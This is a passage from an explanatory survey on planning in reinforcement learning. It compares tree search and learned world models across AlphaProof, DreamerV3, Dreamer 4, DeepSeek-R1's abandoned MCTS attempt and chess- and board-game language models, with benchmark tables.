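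Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025) applied the same approach to mathematics in *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*. Their system, AlphaProof, writes proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. A position consists of the facts established so far and the goals that remain. A move is a *tactic*, a short line of text that tells Lean, for example, to simplify an expression. Lean either rejects the tactic or carries it out and returns the new goals.

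A network with 3 billion parameters proposes tactics and estimates how many steps remain. There are too many possible lines of text to list, so the search samples tactics, as Sampled MuZero does with actions, and draws more of them at nodes it visits often. It merges tactics that lead to the same position. Some tactics split a goal into parts that must all be proved. If one part needs three more steps and another needs seven, the split has a value of −7, the negative of the longer branch's length. The search favours the part that looks harder, because proving the easier part is useless if the harder one is impossible.

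AlphaProof searches a tree both in training and in use. Unlike AlphaZero, it keeps one tree for the whole attempt and never commits to a move, because a simulated step in Lean is also a real step. MuZero, by contrast, has to act, observe what happened and search again. AlphaProof also trains its policy on the tactics in the proofs and disproofs it completes, rather than on visit counts as AlphaZero does.

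AlphaProof avoids MuZero's hardest problem because Lean is an exact model. Search is most useful when it finds a good move that the policy underrates, but He and colleagues found that MuZero's learned model is least accurate for those unlikely moves. Lean is just as accurate for tactics the agent has never tried. AlphaProof's value estimates can still be wrong, but this only wastes time because Lean checks the finished proof. With a learned model, one false step could invalidate the rest of a long proof.

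Hubert and colleagues measured how many problems AlphaProof solved with different amounts of computation per problem. The problems included non-geometry questions from past International Mathematical Olympiads and questions from the Putnam, a competition for undergraduates.

| Computation per problem | Olympiad | Putnam |
|---|---|---|
| Search, 2 TPU-minutes | 33.2% | 27.9% |
| Search, 12 TPU-hours | 43.7% | 39.4% |
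| Extra training, 50 TPU-days | 53.9% | 45.5% |
| Extra training, 500 TPU-days | 58.3% | 56.1% |

AlphaProof solved about 11 percentage points more of the problems when it searched 360 times as long. Some of that gain may come from repeated independent attempts rather than from larger trees. AlphaProof needed further training to solve the hardest problems. A language model writes hundreds of thousands of variants of each one, such as simpler or more general versions, and AlphaProof practises on them.

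At the 2024 Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the six problems, with two to three days of such training for each. A separate system solved the geometry problem, and their combined score was 28 out of 42, one point short of a gold medal. In 2025, language models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind achieved gold-medal scores with proofs in ordinary language, so formal tree search is not the only way to reach that level.

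Lean can verify a proof only after someone has translated the problem into Lean. Experts did this by hand for the 2024 Olympiad. AlphaProof's own translation program correctly translated 60% of 50 sample Olympiad problems on the first attempt. Wrong translations did little harm in training, because they were still valid problems to practise on. The approach also took a lot of computation, about 80,000 TPU-days for the main training and 100,000 for the translations. It depends on having a checker such as Lean, and no equivalent exists for physical tasks such as a robot's work in a kitchen.

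### Practising inside a learned model

The Dreamer agents use a learned model without tree search. *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2025) presented the third version, DreamerV3. Its model predicts hidden states much as MuZero's does. In training, the agent starts from a recorded situation and runs its current policy inside the model for up to 16 steps. A value network, called the critic, estimates the rewards beyond that point.

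DreamerV3's training makes the actions in an imagined sequence more likely if the sequence earns a higher return than the critic predicted. If the return is 12, the critic predicted 10, and returns typically spread over a range of 4, the update has a weight of (12 − 10)/4 = 0.5. DreamerV3 treats the return as a fixed number, so no gradient passes back through the imagined steps, just as none passes through MuZero's search. When the agent plays the real game, it samples actions from its policy without looking ahead.

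MuZero compares several futures before each move, while DreamerV3 follows one imagined path at a time and relies on averages over many paths. DreamerV3's model probably has the easier task, because the current policy chooses the imagined actions, so they stay close to the actions the agent actually takes.

*Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023), the preprint of the same work, gives both agents' scores after 200 million frames of each Atari game.

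| | MuZero | DreamerV3 |
|---|---|---|
| Median, 57 games | 693% | 830% |
| Mean, 57 games | 3,054% | 3,381% |
| Breakout | 799 | 384 |
| Ms. Pacman | 51,310 | 24,079 |
| Chopper Command | 8,945 | 802,698 |
| Private Eye | 100 | 26,432 |

DreamerV3 is ahead on both averages, and each game took under eight days on a single graphics card. But MuZero's developers reported a median of 1,006% in 2021 for the same number of frames, which would put MuZero ahead. Given how much test settings vary between papers, the two agents are close overall, though their scores differ widely in individual games.

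The order is clearer with only two hours of play per game. EfficientZero, which searches a tree, has a mean of 190% and a median of 109% in the preprint, against 125% and 49% for DreamerV3. However, Hafner and colleagues point out that EfficientZero reset levels early, which gave it more varied data.

DreamerV3 learned more than 150 tasks with the same settings. One was Minecraft, an open-ended game in which a player must collect materials and make tools before mining a diamond. The agent earned a reward for each of 12 items along the way. In all ten training runs it found at least one diamond within 100 million steps, although by the end it did so in only 0.4% of episodes. Three model-free agents never found one. The test did not include a MuZero agent.

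Hafner and colleagues tested DreamerV3 at sizes from 12 million to 400 million parameters on two tasks, and the larger versions scored higher and needed less experience. Exploration remained difficult for DreamerV3, which scored 0.01 out of 1 on a set of small exploration tests in the preprint, compared with 0.68 for a version of DQN built to explore.

When Hafner and colleagues stopped the image-reconstruction loss from shaping DreamerV3's hidden states, performance fell much further than when they stopped the reward and value losses from doing so. This shows that a successful agent can rely mainly on information that MuZero's training doesn't use, though it doesn't show that adding a reconstruction loss would improve MuZero.

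### A model that learns from video

A model whose loss does not depend on rewards can also learn from recordings that contain none. Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) used this in Dreamer 4, a transformer-based agent with 2 billion parameters described in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*. They trained it on 2,541 hours of Minecraft played by people, without letting it play the game itself.

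The program first learned to predict video frames, then to imitate the players' actions and predict rewards. Finally, it trained its policy inside its own model, as DreamerV3 does. A penalty kept the new policy close to the imitated one, much as the policy prior keeps MuZero's search close to actions the policy already rates as likely.

In 1,000 one-hour test episodes, Dreamer 4 made an iron pickaxe in 29% and found a diamond in 0.7%. An agent built on Gemma 3, a pretrained model for images and text, made the pickaxe in 11%. Practice inside Dreamer 4's model raised success rates above those of imitation alone, most of all for the hardest items. The diamond rate is not comparable with DreamerV3's, because that agent had simpler controls, faster digging and half as much time.

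Hafner and colleagues also asked a person to play inside the model, which directly tests whether it responds correctly to unusual actions. The player completed 14 of 16 tasks, such as building a wall, compared with five in the best earlier Minecraft model. But the model's memory covers only 9.6 seconds, and objects in the player's inventory sometimes change by themselves.

The model could learn from most of its training video without a record of the keys pressed. Having actions for just 100 of the 2,541 hours gave at least 85% of the improvement in prediction scores that came from having actions for all of them, compared with having none. MuZero could not learn from ordinary video in this way because its loss requires actions, rewards and search results for every step.

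Speed is a practical obstacle to adding tree search to Dreamer 4, which generates 21 frames per second on one high-end graphics card. Fifty simulations run one after another would take about 2.4 seconds, but the agent has to act every twentieth of a second. The controls also allow about a billion combinations of keys and mouse movements. Sampling actions would deal with the number of combinations, but the search would still need a much faster model or many simulations run in parallel.

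### Language models

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The result of each choice is known exactly, because the next state is the old text plus the new token, but judging whether a partial answer is good is much harder.

In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek published its reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 and described an attempt to train it in the style of AlphaZero. The team divided answers into smaller steps, searched over them with MCTS and a learned value model, and planned to alternate search and training repeatedly. The attempt failed for two reasons. First, text has far more possible continuations than chess, and limiting each node's expansion left the search stuck on mediocre answers. Second, the value model was hard to train, and without a better one the search could not keep improving the policy. The team said MCTS can still help a model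 that is already trained if it has a good value estimate.

The successful method was to have the model write several complete answers to each question, check the final results with a program, and make the better answers more likely. This requires no search tree and no estimate of how good an unfinished answer is. Hubert and colleagues note that DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o1 both kept improving with more computation, in training and when answering questions, though each further gain needed several times as much computation as the last.

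AlphaProof also chooses among lines of text, so working with text can't by itself explain DeepSeek's failure. Lean rejects invalid tactics, shows what remains to be proved after each valid one, and determines with certainty whether a proof is complete. An ordinary written argument provides no such feedback until it reaches an answer.

Board games allow a closer comparison with MuZero. *Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models* (2024) tested two kinds of search. In external search, an ordinary program runs MCTS, while a single language model proposes moves, estimates values and writes out the next positions. As in MuZero, the program searches an explicit tree using a learned model, but the positions are represented as text instead of hidden states. In internal search, the language model learns to write out a search tree and then choose a move. The trained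 model kept track of the board reliably throughout a game, which general language models often fail to do even in noughts and crosses. Search made it considerably stronger and brought it to grandmaster level in chess.

A network can also play chess at that level without searching during play. In 2024, Anian Ruoss and colleagues at DeepMind trained a transformer with 270 million parameters on 10 million games, using Stockfish's move evaluations as targets. It scores each legal move and plays the best one. Against human players in online blitz, it reached a rating of 2,895. The network may contain what Oh calls an implicit world model, but it has no separate dynamics function that a program could unroll. Its strength still came from search, because Stockfish had searched the positions to produce the training targets.

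Companies disclose too little about how they train their newest commercial language models for outsiders to tell whether the training includes tree search. The models' results are therefore not evidence for or against MCTS.

### The tree and the model as separate questions

| System | Model of consequences | Tree in training | Tree in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuZero for VP9 | learned | yes | no, in the published tests |
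| AlphaTensor, AlphaDev | exact | yes | no separate stage |
| AlphaProof | exact | yes | yes |
| DreamerV3, Dreamer 4 | learned | no | no |
| Board-game language model | learned | examples for internal search | yes, run by a program or written as text |
| Chess transformer | none | Stockfish's, for targets | no |
| DeepSeek-R1 | exact | tried and dropped | no |

AlphaProof is good evidence that tree search remains useful when the network is large and the problem is hard. DeepSeek's experience shows that knowing the exact consequences of each action is not enough to make search useful. The search also needs a manageable set of moves and a value estimate that can tell good partial solutions from bad ones. Neither system provides evidence about learned models of the environment, because neither had to learn what its actions would do.

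The evidence for learned models comes mainly from Dreamer, which does not use tree search. All the systems here that learned a model also had training targets in addition to MuZero's rewards, values and policies. The VP9 agent predicted measurements of the encoding, Dreamer reconstructed images, and the language model wrote out board positions. This pattern is stronger than anything these systems show about planning. The published comparisons of Dreamer with MuZero change the model, its losses and the planner together, so they can't show whether tree search inside Dreamer's model would work better than practice inside it, given the same amount of computation.
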